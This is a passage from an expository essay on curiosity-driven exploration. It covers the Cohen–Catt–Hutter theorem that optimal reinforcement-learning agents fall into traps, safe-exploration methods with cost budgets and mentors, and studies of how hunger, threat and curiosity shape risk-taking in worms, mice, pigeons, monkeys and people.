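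The way returns were calculated at game over probably contributed to the agent's repeated jumps near the skull in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Its task return stopped at game over, but by then it had little task reward left to lose. Its bonus return continued, so dying only meant that it had to make its way back. It still had a reason to survive each jump, because it could then jump again. This is compatible with the earlier finding that curious agents avoid death, since in both cases the agent stays alive for what it can see. In this game, the rarest sights within reach were next to the skull.

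All of this assumes that the agent can start again after a fatal mistake. An agent trained in a simulator that always restarts learns to treat a fatal fall as only a delay, but a real robot that falls may not get another attempt.

### A guarantee that leads into traps

Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes ergodicity, which means that an agent can get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) asked what happens without this assumption.

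Their agent acts forever, without restarts, and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. They divide its discounted future reward by the sum of the discount factors, so its value also lies between 0 and 1, and a value of 1 means the highest reward at every step. The possible environments include every one whose probabilities a computer program can calculate to any desired precision. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every one of these environments, the following holds with probability 1:

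V*(history) − V^π(history) → 0

Here V^π is the value of the agent's policy π given the history so far, and V* is the value of the best policy from the same point. A weaker version requires only that the average gap shrinks to zero. The standard is lenient because it ignores past losses. For example, an agent in a trap where every action earns nothing counts as optimal whatever it does.

The theorem also relies on the No Heaven Assumption, that no course of action in the true environment brings the value close to 1. Under this assumption, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is accessible if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some fixed plan would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε. The agent therefore either destroys itself or ends up with no such recurring opportunity to do so. The second outcome is called incapacitation,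 because an agent in the real world that can't even destroy itself has lost much of its power to act.

The proof shows that the agent must keep trying everything:

1. Choose any plan, such as drinking from an unlabelled bottle, and suppose that the agent finds the bottle again and again but drinks only n times in its whole existence.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one until the agent has drunk n + 1 times, and then gives the highest reward forever.
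3. The agent never takes drink n + 1, so it has the same experiences in both environments and behaves the same way.
4. In the imagined environment, the agent could have a value of 1 whenever it finds the bottle, but by the No Heaven Assumption its actual value stays below that. The gap never closes, although the agent's guarantee covers this environment too. The supposition must therefore be false, and the agent drinks infinitely often.
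5. If each drink destroys the agent with a probability of at least ε, its chance of surviving N drinks is at most (1 − ε)^N, which shrinks to zero.

With ε = 0.001, the chance of survival is at most 37% after 1,000 drinks and about 0.005% after 10,000. The argument extends to plans of several actions, one action at a time.

Exploring less and less often doesn't protect an agent from irreversible loss. BayesExp and Inq, two of the agents that Cohen and colleagues review, explore to gain information. They have only a finite amount to learn, so they explore ever more rarely, but the number of times they explore still grows without limit.

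### Which agents escape the theorem

The theorem doesn't specify how long destruction takes, so it may come long after the working life of any machine. The theorem also applies only when a danger keeps recurring with a probability of at least ε, so an agent may survive a trap that it meets only once. Finally, it covers only agents with the guarantee, which a deep agent with an RND bonus lacks. The theorem therefore doesn't predict that such an agent will be destroyed, but this doesn't make the agent safe.

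A Bayes-optimal agent can avoid danger by ceasing to explore. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always pays 0.5. Another pays 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent initially believes there is an even chance that it will never pay. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start raises the expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, its estimate of the probability that the action will never pay rises to 102/103. Another attempt then has an expected value of at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying. It may miss a better reward forever, so it isn't asymptotically optimal, but Cohen and colleagues consider its caution reasonable.

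Prior knowledge also helps. Step 4 of the proof works only because the agent can't rule out a world in which one more drink leads to permanent bliss. An agent that could rule out such worlds wouldn't need to keep drinking.

### Exploring with a mentor

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Most of the time, Mentee takes the action with the highest expected reward. Sometimes it lets the mentor choose instead, and it does so more often when the expected information gain about the environment or the mentor's policy is higher.

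The probability that Mentee hands over to the mentor provably falls to zero, and in the long run Mentee provably earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. But these proofs do not guarantee that Mentee is safe. The mentor may make a mistake, and Mentee may misjudge a situation and destroy itself when acting alone.

In their test, the agents moved around a 10 × 10 grid in which each cell had a 0.2 probability of holding a trap. An agent that fell into a trap received a reward of −30 at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee let the mentor act on about 7% of its steps and earned more reward on average than the mentor, BayesExp, Inq and a third asymptotically optimal agent. Those three agents kept exploring until they fell into traps. The comparison favoured Mentee because only Mentee had access to the mentor's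 knowledge of the traps.

A mentor could also watch the agent and block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues prefer this where the mentor can recognise every danger in time. They doubt that a mentor always can, because one who never takes dangerous actions may still fail to recognise one that the agent is about to take.

### Why a smaller bonus weight doesn't bound the harm

Lowering the bonus weight λ sometimes does nothing to make a reckless agent more careful. Until the agent has found any task reward, its objective is λ times the bonus, so the same policy is best for every λ above zero. The same is true once no more task reward is within reach, as with the agent that played with the skull.

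When a lower λ does reduce risky behaviour, it makes harm rarer, but the chance of harm still grows with the number of episodes. Suppose a robot tries a risky manoeuvre in one episode out of 100, and each attempt has a 1% chance of wrecking it. Over 10,000 episodes it makes 100 attempts, and the chance of at least one wreck is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. If a lower λ makes the attempts ten times rarer, the chance falls to about 10% over 10,000 episodes but reaches 63% again over 100,000.

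Adding a penalty for accidents to the reward has a similar weakness. If the penalty is 10 and the chance of an accident is 1%, the average penalty per attempt is 0.1, so any weighted bonus above 0.1 still makes the attempt worthwhile.

### Limits on expected cost

Researchers on safe exploration usually measure harm separately. In a constrained Markov decision process, each step has a cost as well as a reward, for example 1 for every collision, and the designer sets a budget d:

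maximise J_reward(π), subject to J_cost(π) ≤ d

J_cost is the expected total cost of an episode. A larger bonus doesn't raise the limit on J_cost. For exploration to be safe, every policy the agent uses during training must stay within that limit, not just the last one. *SHAPO* (2026) therefore sums the expected costs of all these policies. It also warns against policies whose cost is low on average but occasionally very high.

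An agent can follow its curiosity within such a limit. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) first had its agent ignore the task and seek out the situations where its model's predictions were least certain. The agent could use only policies that would stay within the budget under every model still consistent with its data. As exploration ruled out more of these models, more policies counted as safe, so the agent could explore more widely.

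In two simple control tasks, the safe agent committed no safety violations in ten episodes of exploration, while an unconstrained explorer and a version that relied on its average model both committed some. The safe agent's caution lowered its final task reward. In harder tasks with camera images, it also needed 200,000 steps of practice during which violations didn't count.

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) applies the limit d to individual actions. If changing an action to explore would push the expected cost above d, the method makes the change smaller.

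### A race car that learned within its budget

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, gave their agent, SOOPER, a cautious policy to fall back on. This policy comes from a simulator or from recorded data. Before each action at step t, the agent checks whether

cost so far + γ^t · Q_cost(state, action) < d

Q_cost is a deliberately high estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. It includes a penalty for the model's uncertainty. If the cost so far plus Q_cost is below the budget, the agent takes its own action. Otherwise the cautious policy takes over. Suppose the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 6, and ignore discounting. If an action in familiar territory has an estimate of 3, the total is 9 and the agent takes it. If uncertainty raises the estimate to 5, the total is 11 and the cautious policy acts instead.

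The curiosity bonus and the safety check both use the learned model's uncertainty. When the agent plans in that model, it receives a bonus for going where the model is uncertain, so unfamiliar places attract the agent but also make the safety check stricter. A higher bonus weight may lead the agent to propose riskier actions, but it doesn't raise the safety budget.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode. The proof assumes that the fallback policy is safe, that the environment changes smoothly, and that the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable. In practice, they estimate uncertainty from disagreement within an ensemble of neural networks, and these estimates may not be reliable enough for the guarantee to hold.

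SOOPER was tested on a real remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands per second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. Over five training runs, the car ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy it started from, and the average measured cost stayed within the limit throughout. SOOPER also stayed within the limit throughout training in five simulated tasks, where the fallback policy came from a simulator with slightly wrong physics. The race-car test compared SOOPER only with its starting policy, so it doesn't show how much the bonus contributed. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports safe and efficient exploration without an explicit bonus, including on real robots.

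### What a cost limit can miss

A limit on expected cost per episode bounds the rate of accidents, not their total. If a wreck has a cost of 1 and the limit d is 0.01, the limit allows an average of one wrecked robot per 100 episodes, or 100 in 10,000. To keep the chance of any wreck in 10,000 episodes below 1%, a designer would need to set d to about one in a million. Discounting weakens the limit further, because at γ = 0.99 a wreck at step 200 counts as only 0.13. Wendl and colleagues leave it to future work to keep the agent out of particular states with high probability.

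The probability of a rare accident is also hard to estimate. An action that wrecks the robot once in 1,000 attempts has a 90% chance of causing no damage in the first 100. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) points out that the costs of such an action may not vary until the first accident. Its algorithm therefore doesn't treat low variation in past costs as evidence that an action is safe.

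The method in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) adds a cost to states that resemble those where the agent has met high costs before. This "intrinsic cost" is the opposite of a novelty bonus because it grows as the agent remembers more harm. It can keep a robot from repeating a collision it survived, but it can't prevent a fatal first collision.

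## How hunger, threat and energy state control exploration in animals

The safe agents described above explore within a cost limit that a designer sets in advance. Animals have no fixed limit, and the danger they accept to explore depends on their energy reserves and what they could lose. Biologists have traced parts of this control to particular brain cells.

### Why a starving animal should take more risks

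Behavioural ecologists treat foraging as a series of decisions. *C. elegans foraging as a model for understanding the neuronal basis of decision-making* (Haley and Chalasani, 2024) lists three of them: how to search for food, what to eat, and when to leave and look for a new source. Predators make all of these decisions harder. In a 1990 review, Lima and Dill concluded that many kinds of animals adjust when, where and what they eat according to the risk of being eaten.

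Suppose an animal can spend the night in its burrow or explore an unfamiliar patch of ground, where a predator has a 5% chance of killing it. If it survives the predator, it has a 50% chance of finding food. A well-fed animal has a 98% chance of surviving the night without food and a 100% chance with it. For a starving animal, the chances are 40% and 95%.

| Animal | Chance of survival if it stays | Chance of survival if it explores |
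|---|---|---|
| Well fed | 0.98 | 0.95 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.94 |
| Starving | 0.40 | 0.95 × (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40) = 0.64 |

The patch holds the same food and danger in both cases, but exploring it leaves the fed animal four percentage points worse off and the starving one 24 points better off.

Clark described a related rule in 1994, the asset-protection principle. The more offspring an animal can still expect, the more it should protect its life. Let V be that expected number, g the amount that a visit to the patch would add to it, and μ the probability that the visit kills the animal. Exploring pays if

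(1 − μ)(V + g) > V, or g > μV/(1 − μ)

At μ = 0.05, an animal that expects ten offspring should go only if the patch adds more than 0.53 offspring, while one that expects two should go if it adds more than 0.11. The same formula applies to hunger. A starving animal has poor prospects unless it eats, so V is small, and a meal greatly improves them, so g is large.

### Hunger against harm in a worm

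The nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, also has to weigh food against risk. *Satiety behavior is regulated by ASI/ASH reciprocal antagonism* (2018) studied how worms respond to food cues that are both attractive and aversive. A hungrier animal should accept more risk in this situation. It traces the decision to two types of sensory neuron, ASI and ASH, that work against each other.

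*Intestinal pathogens override hunger-driven decision-making via immune regulation of central serotonin signaling* (2026) reports that harmful bacteria in a worm's gut can override the effect of hunger on its choices, because the immune response to the bacteria changes serotonin signalling in the nervous system.

### What hunger neurons suppress

Much of the research in mice concerns AgRP neurons, cells in the hypothalamus that release agouti-related peptide, become active during a fast and drive the animal to eat. In *Need-based prioritization of behavior*, Burnett, Funderburk and colleagues (2019) measured how much hunger suppresses the drive to mate. They put food and a sexually receptive female into a male's cage for 20 minutes. They tested the males when fed, after 18 and 48 hours without food, and when fed but with light activating their AgRP neurons. The hungrier the males were, the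 more they ate and the less they mated, and they mated least while the light was on.

Hunger reduced the time males spent mating only when there was food in the cage. Without food, they spent about the same amount of time mating however hungry they were. Males also ate less when the female was there, at every level of hunger. Stimulating AgRP neurons with light exaggerates hunger, because these neurons normally stop firing once a mouse has found food.

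Burnett and colleagues also put females into a strange male's cage. The females ate less there than at home even when the male was absent, and less still when he was present. When he was absent, hungry females still ate more than fed ones, so the setting reduced the effect of hunger but did not eliminate it.

Hunger also makes mice less anxious, which affects exploration more directly. In *AGRP neurons modulate fasting-induced anxiolytic effects* (2019), mice were much less anxious in an open arena and on a raised maze after a 24-hour fast than after a 12-hour fast or with free access to food. Activating AgRP neurons reduced anxiety in fed mice, and inactivating them weakened the effect of fasting. In *Food Seeking in a Risky Environment* (2017), hungry mice spent more time eating a treat in the exposed part of a large arena, as did mice given ghrelin, a hunger hormone from the gut.

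Neuropeptide Y, a signalling molecule that AgRP neurons release in large amounts, is one candidate for the link. According to *NPY-mediated synaptic plasticity in the extended amygdala prioritizes feeding during starvation* (2024), no other molecule of its kind is as strongly linked to both increased hunger and reduced anxiety. *A lateral hypothalamic neuronal population expressing leptin receptors counteracts anxiety* (2025) describes another way the brain can reduce anxiety, in which cells that respond to leptin, a hormone from fat tissue, help mice overcome anxiety so that they can feed or explore.

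These circuits affect aggression as well as exploration. In *Integration of hunger and hormonal state gates infant-directed aggression* (2025), virgin female mice became more likely to attack pups after a few hours without food, and the effect depended on their hormonal state. AgRP neurons drove the attacks through a connection to another part of the hypothalamus.

### Why a new object both attracts and frightens

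A novelty bonus only attracts an agent to new things, but a mouse that meets a new object approaches it, retreats and approaches again. One of the mouse's dopamine pathways seems to cause this caution.

Dopamine's role differs between parts of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain. Menegas, Babayan and colleagues (2017), in *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling*, recorded dopamine signals in two of these parts while mice learned what various cues predicted. In the ventral striatum, dopamine did not respond to a new cue until the mouse had learned to associate it with reward. In the tail, at the back of the striatum, dopamine responded strongly to new cues from the start, and the response then declined to a level that depended on what the cue predicted.

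The tail signal therefore changes over time as a novelty bonus does, but it has the opposite effect on behaviour. *Corticonigral projections recruit substantia nigra pars lateralis dopaminergic neurons* summarises earlier experiments in which stimulating the dopamine fibres in the tail made animals avoid new objects, and destroying those fibres reduced avoidance.

In *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling*, Kamath, Lodder and colleagues (2025) asked whether hunger acts on this signal. They let mice get used to an empty arena for two days, then put a plastic toy brick near one corner for about 25 minutes. The arena contained no food. Nine hungry mice spent more time at the brick than eight fed mice, although they did not approach it significantly more often. They also spent more of that time with their tails exposed to it. A wary mouse stretches its nose towards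 an object and keeps its tail behind, so the hungry mice seem to have been bolder on each visit.

In both groups, dopamine in the tail of the striatum rose as a mouse began to retreat from the brick. The rise was about the same size in hungry and fed mice during the first few visits, but it faded faster in the hungry mice. This may mean that hungry mice start out as wary as fed ones but get used to the object sooner.

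Kamath and colleagues then tested the causal link in both directions. In hungry mice, they used light to trigger dopamine release whenever the mice came within 7 cm of the brick, matching the strength of the response to a foot shock. These mice explored the brick less than hungry controls but ate as much afterwards, so the light had made them less bold but not less hungry. Activating AgRP neurons in fed mice increased exploration and weakened the dopamine response. Inhibiting these neurons in hungry mice had the opposite effects.

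The manipulations are strong evidence that this pathway can control exploration, but they don't establish what the signal represents. Kamath and colleagues interpret it as an error in predicting threat, but it also rose when mice picked up chocolate pellets, which pose no obvious threat. The route from the AgRP neurons is also uncertain. The researchers found a working connection in only 3 of the 13 cells they tested in the most likely relay, and they expect other circuits to contribute.

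In another test, a mock predator charged noisily at mice that left their shelter to collect food. The fed mice almost entirely stopped collecting, while the hungry ones continued. The survival calculation predicts this pattern.

The hungry mice moved in more predictable sequences than the fed ones, which Kamath and colleagues consider consistent with an efficient search pattern. In an artificial agent, this effect of hunger would correspond to a stronger directed bonus rather than a larger ε in ε-greedy exploration, which would make the agent's actions more random.

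Other circuits seem to drive attraction to new things. *Seeking motivation and reward*, a review, describes a pathway that runs from the prefrontal cortex through the zona incerta, a thin region below the thalamus, to the midbrain. Activating parts of this pathway increased intensive investigation, and deactivating them reduced it, but neither changed more superficial investigation. Hunger may also act on the zona incerta. *Neurocircuitry of Predatory Hunting* reports that the hunger hormone ghrelin activates certain neurons there, and that stimulating them with light causes binge-like eating. It is unclear whether the neurons that respond to ghrelin are the ones that drive novelty seeking.

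### Exploration that need does not switch off

Need and danger do not fully control exploration in animals. In 1930, Nissen showed that rats will cross an electrified grid to reach a maze with unfamiliar objects in it, even when they have no food to gain.

In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) let mice move freely between their home cages and a dark maze for seven hours. The maze had 63 junctions and 64 dead ends, and for ten thirsty mice one of the dead ends held a water port. All ten found it within about half an hour, and after about ten drinks they usually took the shortest route to it. Yet they spent 84% of their time in the maze exploring, compared with 95% for nine mice that had plenty of water at home. They went on exploring after about 90% of drinks.

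These mice gave up very little by exploring, so the result is weak evidence that curiosity outweighs thirst. The port gave one drop and then nothing for 90 seconds, and a practised run to it took as little as two seconds, so a mouse could explore for most of each interval without missing a drop. The mice were also only mildly thirsty. The result is better evidence that exploration continues without any need. Mice with free water spent 44% of the night in the maze, compared with 47% for the thirsty mice, and the two groups searched it equally efficiently. Thirst changed how often the mice interrupted their exploration but barely changed how they explored.

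Experiments in which animals must give up reward to get information provide a stricter test. *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards* (Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka, 2009) found that monkeys like to learn in advance how much water they will get, even though knowing doesn't change the amount. *Orbitofrontal cortex uses distinct codes for different choice attributes* (Blanchard, Hayden and Bromberg-Martin, 2015) showed that monkeys will reliably give up water for such information. According to a University of Rochester account, they gave up about 25% of the water.

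The two monkey studies also provide evidence about how a brain might combine curiosity with reward. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka found that dopamine neurons that signal expected water also signal the preference for information, as if both were added into one total. Blanchard and colleagues found that the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in judging options, encodes different attributes of a choice separately. This resembles an agent with separate value heads for task reward and curiosity bonus.

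Mice also give up water for advance information. Columbia University's Zuckerman Institute reports that mice chose the information more often the longer they had to wait for the drink. They may therefore choose it partly because it shortens the period of uncertainty.

Zentall and Stagner (2010), in *Maladaptive choice behaviour by pigeons*, found an even larger sacrifice. One option always gave a pigeon three pellets. The other gave ten pellets on 20% of trials and none on the rest, an average of two, and a different signal preceded each outcome. The pigeons preferred the second option, even though it gave them a third less food on average.

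These pigeons may not have been curious. A signal that always precedes ten pellets can become attractive through association, and the bird may then choose the option for the chance of seeing that signal, whether or not it wants to know the outcome. The same objection applies in principle to the monkeys.

Species also differ. *Rats’ performance in a suboptimal choice procedure implemented in a natural-foraging analogue* compares experiments that offered animals either a 20% chance of food with clear signals of whether food was coming, or a 50% chance without them. Pigeons and starlings strongly preferred the 20% option, but in most studies rats chose the 50% option.

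Hunger can make animals give up more food in exchange for reliable signals. In *Hungry pigeons make suboptimal choices, less hungry pigeons do not*, Laude, Pattison and Zentall (2012) offered pigeons a 50% chance of food with reliable signals or a 75% chance with less reliable ones. The hungry pigeons chose the 50% option, although they needed food the most.

### A reward that depends on need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give a formal account of how need could change the value of an outcome. They describe the body by a list of quantities h_i, such as blood sugar and temperature, each with an ideal value h*_i, its set point. The animal's drive is its distance from those set points:

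D = ( Σ |h*_i − h_i|^n )^(1/m), with n > m > 1

The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive from a single need is the square of the deficit. One unit of food is then worth 4 − 1 = 3 to an animal that is two units short, and 64 − 49 = 15 to one that is eight units short. Other needs lower the value of food. If the first animal is also four units short of water, the same unit of food reduces its drive only from √(16 + 256) to √(1 + 256), so it is worth about 0.5.

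This reward closely resembles potential-based shaping with φ = −D. Shaping would pay D(before) − γD(after), and those payments cancel over time, so they could not motivate anything. Without the factor γ, the discounted rewards add up to

D₀ − (1 − γ) · (D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

where D₀ is the drive at the start. Maximising reward is therefore the same as keeping the discounted drive as low as possible, which is Keramati and Gutkin's central result. At γ = 1 the second term vanishes, and the animal would have no reason to eat today instead of next week.

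Later, *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applied the theory to dopamine responses to salt, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024) applied it to artificial agents with deep networks.

The theory does not explain the pigeons' choices, however. It predicts that animals prefer a certain meal to a gamble with the same average, because each additional pellet reduces the drive by less than the one before. For a pigeon that is 20 pellets short, three certain pellets reduce the drive by 400 − 289 = 111, and a 20% chance of ten reduces it by 0.2 × (400 − 100) = 60 on average, but the birds took the gamble. The theory also does not explain why mice with plenty of food and water spend much of the night in a maze, since it predicts that an animal at its set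 points gains nothing from exploring. To describe these animals, the reward needs an additional term that does not depend on bodily need.

Keramati and Gutkin add a constant extra reward, T, for very tasty food. Their simulated animals then keep eating after they have met their needs, until they settle above the set point. A curiosity bonus with a fixed weight would enter the reward formula in the same way.

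### What a fixed bonus weight leaves out

In the mixed objective, one unit of task reward is worth the same however long the agent has gone without any. With a drive-based reward, food is worth more to a hungrier animal, so hunger can change whether it explores even when the curiosity bonus is constant. Suppose visiting a new place gives a weighted bonus of 5 and a known food source gives one unit of food. An animal that is two units short explores because the food is worth only 3 to it, but at eight units short the food is worth 15, so it eats first. The bonus weight λ is the same in both cases, but making the food worth five times as much has the same effect on the choice as dividing λ by five.

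Need can also start exploration. Suppose the animal knows of no food, and a new place gives no bonus but has a 20% chance of containing one unit. The danger of going there is equivalent to a loss of 1. The visit is worth 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 to an animal two units short and 3 − 1 = 2 to one eight units short, so only the hungrier animal goes. A rule that lowered λ as need increased would miss this case. The calculation doesn't explain why the hungry mice also spent longer at a toy brick that held no food.

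A growing need also limits distraction. An agent with a fixed λ can watch a noisy television forever, because it loses no more per step by missing the task reward as time passes. Under the drive-based objective with γ = 0.99, each step carries a penalty of about 0.01 times the square of the deficit. If the television gives a weighted bonus of 1 per step, the penalty exceeds the bonus once the deficit passes 10, and an agent that knows where to find food has good reason to leave.

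Of the artificial methods described earlier, EIPO comes closest to this, because it gives the task reward more weight when exploration reduces that reward too much. But it adjusts one weight for all situations as training proceeds, whereas hunger changes an animal's priorities within hours and eating changes them back. To change the weight in this way, an agent would need its current deficit as an input, much as SOFE gives the policy its visit counts. Keramati and Gutkin include the internal state in the information their model learns from.

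The comparison with animals is limited in several ways. Most tasks have no set point. A game score can always be higher, so the designer would have to choose a level at which the agent counts as fed. An animal also has no designer whose task reward could define distraction. Its behaviour evolved under selection for survival and reproduction, neither of which is a reward that it receives at each step. The pigeons' preference for early signals about food left them with fewer pellets than they could have earned, but it could be useful outside the laboratory, where such a signal often tells a bird whether to stay or look elsewhere.

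Drive reduction also protects an animal only from harm that builds up gradually. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, agents that began 30 units from the set point learned to return to it, and none of 100,000 went further than 61 units away. Each step outward brought a small punishment, so the agents turned back long before the fatal range. There is no such warning before a cliff or a hidden predator, and there need not be one before the traps in Cohen and colleagues' theorem.

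Designers should be most reluctant to copy the way animals take more risks when they are in need. A starving mouse may die if it stays in its burrow, but a robot that has earned no task reward can usually stop and wait for help, so its lack of success doesn't justify a higher risk of wrecking itself. In SOOPER, the safety budget stays the same however little reward the agent has earned.

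## When human curiosity wins against self-interest

People can say how curious they are, what they expect to happen and how they feel afterwards, whereas it is hard to tell whether a pigeon that gives up food for an early signal wants to know anything. In experiments, people have risked electric shocks and listened to unpleasant sounds to find something out. One experiment tested people in a maze with a version of the noisy TV.

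### Pens that might give a shock

In *The Pandora Effect*, Hsee and Ruan (2016) left 54 students in a waiting room with ten pens, supposedly from an earlier experiment, and told them they could click the pens to pass the time. For one group, red stickers marked the five pens that gave a shock and green stickers marked the five that did not. For the other group, all ten pens had yellow stickers, and the students knew only that some had batteries. Chicago Booth's *Why Curiosity Gets the Better of Us* puts the shocks at about 60 volts. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes*, students with yellow pens clicked about five on average, while the others clicked about one green pen and two red ones.

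This is better evidence that uncertainty makes people click than that it makes them accept more pain. If half of the yellow pens were live, five clicks gave about two and a half shocks, only slightly more than the two the other group knowingly chose. That group also clicked more red pens than green ones, so boredom may explain some of the clicking.

In a second study, every student got ten pens of each colour, and they clicked the uncertain pens most. Boredom alone can't explain that, because pens of any of the three colours could relieve it. In a third study, each of 48 buttons played the sound of either running water or nails on a chalkboard. People clicked about 39 buttons when most had a question mark and about 28 when most had a label, and those with mostly uncertain buttons were less happy afterwards. In a fourth study, people could uncover hidden pictures of insects. Those who first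 had to predict how they would feel about their choice uncovered fewer and felt better overall.

The pen study doesn't seem to have been directly replicated. Research on people who give themselves shocks while alone with their thoughts offers some indirect evidence. *Is thinking really aversive?* notes that in one such study, 57% of participants never pressed the shock button in 15 minutes and only 17% pressed it more than twice. In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, people could choose among four types of shock, one of them random in strength. They showed no clear preference for the random one, although Hsee and Ruan's result might suggest they would. But many said they shocked themselves out of curiosity, and fewer people did so when they had tried each strength before the session.

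### A shock for the secret of a magic trick

Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020), in *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*, compared curiosity with appetite. Participants, who had not eaten for at least two hours, watched a magic trick and rated how curious they were about the solution, or saw a picture of food and rated how much they wanted to eat it. A wheel of fortune then showed the chance of losing, from one in six to five in six, and they chose whether to gamble. If they won, they got a token towards the solution or the food, and if they lost, they got a token towards a longer shock at the end of the experiment.

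The table shows how the rating and the risk of a shock affected the odds of accepting a gamble, with curiosity and food trials combined. The third group did the task in a brain scanner, and about half of them saw trivia questions instead of magic tricks.

| Participants | Odds ratio for a higher rating | Odds ratio for a higher shock risk |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2.11 | 0.46 |
| 29 | 3.95 | 0.25 |
| 61 | 2.12 | 0.34 |

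An odds ratio of 2.11 means that someone who accepts half the gambles would accept about 68% if the rating were one unit higher on the model's scale. In the first group, curiosity and food had almost the same effect when analysed separately (odds ratios of 3.19 and 3.15). In the scanner group, food had the stronger effect, perhaps because the long preparation left people hungrier.

Curiosity did not seem to make the gamble look safer. The second group also estimated their chances of winning, and the data favoured a model in which curiosity had no effect on these estimates by about 180 to 1.

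In the scanner, parts of the striatum were more active when participants accepted a gamble than when they refused one, and the pattern was similar for food and curiosity. Lau and colleagues take this as support for a shared mechanism of "wanting". They acknowledge that the striatum has other functions, so the overlap doesn't show that curiosity and hunger feel alike or follow the same rules. They also didn't vary curiosity independently of the tricks, so a trick that makes people more curious may also differ from other tricks in ways that affect the choice.

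### Disturbing pictures and missed winnings

Oosterwijk found in 2017 that people choose to look at disturbing images. A later brain-imaging study, *Choosing to view morbid information involves reward circuitry*, found more activity in the striatum when people chose to view images of death, violence or harm than when they viewed such material passively. The difference appeared while they anticipated the image, not while they looked at it. According to the paper, this isn't enough to conclude that the choice is "rewarding", because the same regions take part in many psychological processes.

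People also want to know what they have missed. FitzGibbon and colleagues found in 2021 that people would pay for this information and felt worse after getting it. Lau, Sakaki and colleagues studied the same urge in *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking* (2026), using a version of the Balloon Analogue Risk Task. In the standard task, a player earns more with each pump of a virtual balloon but loses the money if it bursts. A player who stops before then may want to know how much more they could have pumped it, even though the answer may bring regret. This information is less clearly useless than the secret of a magic trick, because players may hope it will help with the next balloon.

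### A noisy television for people

In all of these experiments, one choice determined whether a person could find out. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, gave people a longer search that included a random region they could enter, leave and re-enter. Participants saw one image at a time and clicked one of three discs below it to bring up another. They had to reach a goal image five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but not how the images were connected.

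The other 58 images formed three groups:

- Six images formed a path to the goals. At each one, one disc led a step forward and another led to a trap.
- The traps were two images where two of the discs led nowhere useful and the third led back to the start of the path.
- Fifty images formed the random region. One disc at the fourth image on the path led to a random image in this region. From there, two discs led to another random image in the region, and the third always led back to the path.

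Each round began at the first or second image on the path, so anyone who knew the way could finish in five or six clicks. The last step almost always led to the same goal, with about a one in 100 million chance of reaching either of the others. That goal was worth 2 francs for 21 of the participants in the analysis, 3 francs for 19 and 4 francs for 17.

After the first round, the 4-franc group had found the best goal and could earn nothing more by exploring. The 2-franc group had good reason to look for the better goals, although nobody could find them. The random region contained no goals, but every participant entered it at least once. The experimenters ensured this by making the first disc each participant clicked at the fourth image lead there.

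### How long the distraction lasted

In the second half of the first round, participants spent about 14 percentage points less of their time in the traps than in the first half, and about 14 points more in the random region. They were learning to avoid the traps but becoming more attracted to the random region, which was also useless.

In the four later rounds, people who had found a less valuable goal searched longer and spent more of their time in the random region (both correlations with the goal's value were about −0.5). Expecting a better reward therefore prolonged the distraction, but some people in the 4-franc group still spent time in the random region when they had no money to gain.

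The 2-franc group showed no sign of losing interest. *Novelty drives human exploration even when it is suboptimal* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports an average correlation of 0.09 between the round number and the number of clicks, with an error of about 0.1. The data favoured no trend over a trend by 3.7 to 1, which is only moderate evidence. With four rounds per person, a slow decline could easily go unnoticed.

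Most participants knew the way to the goal by the end. When the experimenters asked them to draw the connections between the images, at least 75% drew any given link on the path, and 30 of the 57 drew the whole path correctly. The drawings don't show how well people knew the way in the second round, but ignorance is unlikely to explain all of their searching.

Modirshanechi and colleagues conclude that people overexplored, which is clearest for the 4-franc group. The 2-franc group knew that better goals existed but not how many images there were, and seeing all fifty images in the region at least once takes more than 200 random clicks on average. Their long search was therefore more reasonable than it looks to someone who knows the layout.

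The researchers also excluded four people who took more than three times their group's average number of clicks, treating this as a sign of inattention. Three of the four were in the 4-franc group, which had started with only 20 people. If they were distracted by curiosity rather than inattentive, the analysis leaves out some of the strongest cases of the behaviour it was designed to measure. Excluding them may also have made the effect of expecting a better reward look stronger.

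### Novelty, surprise or information gain

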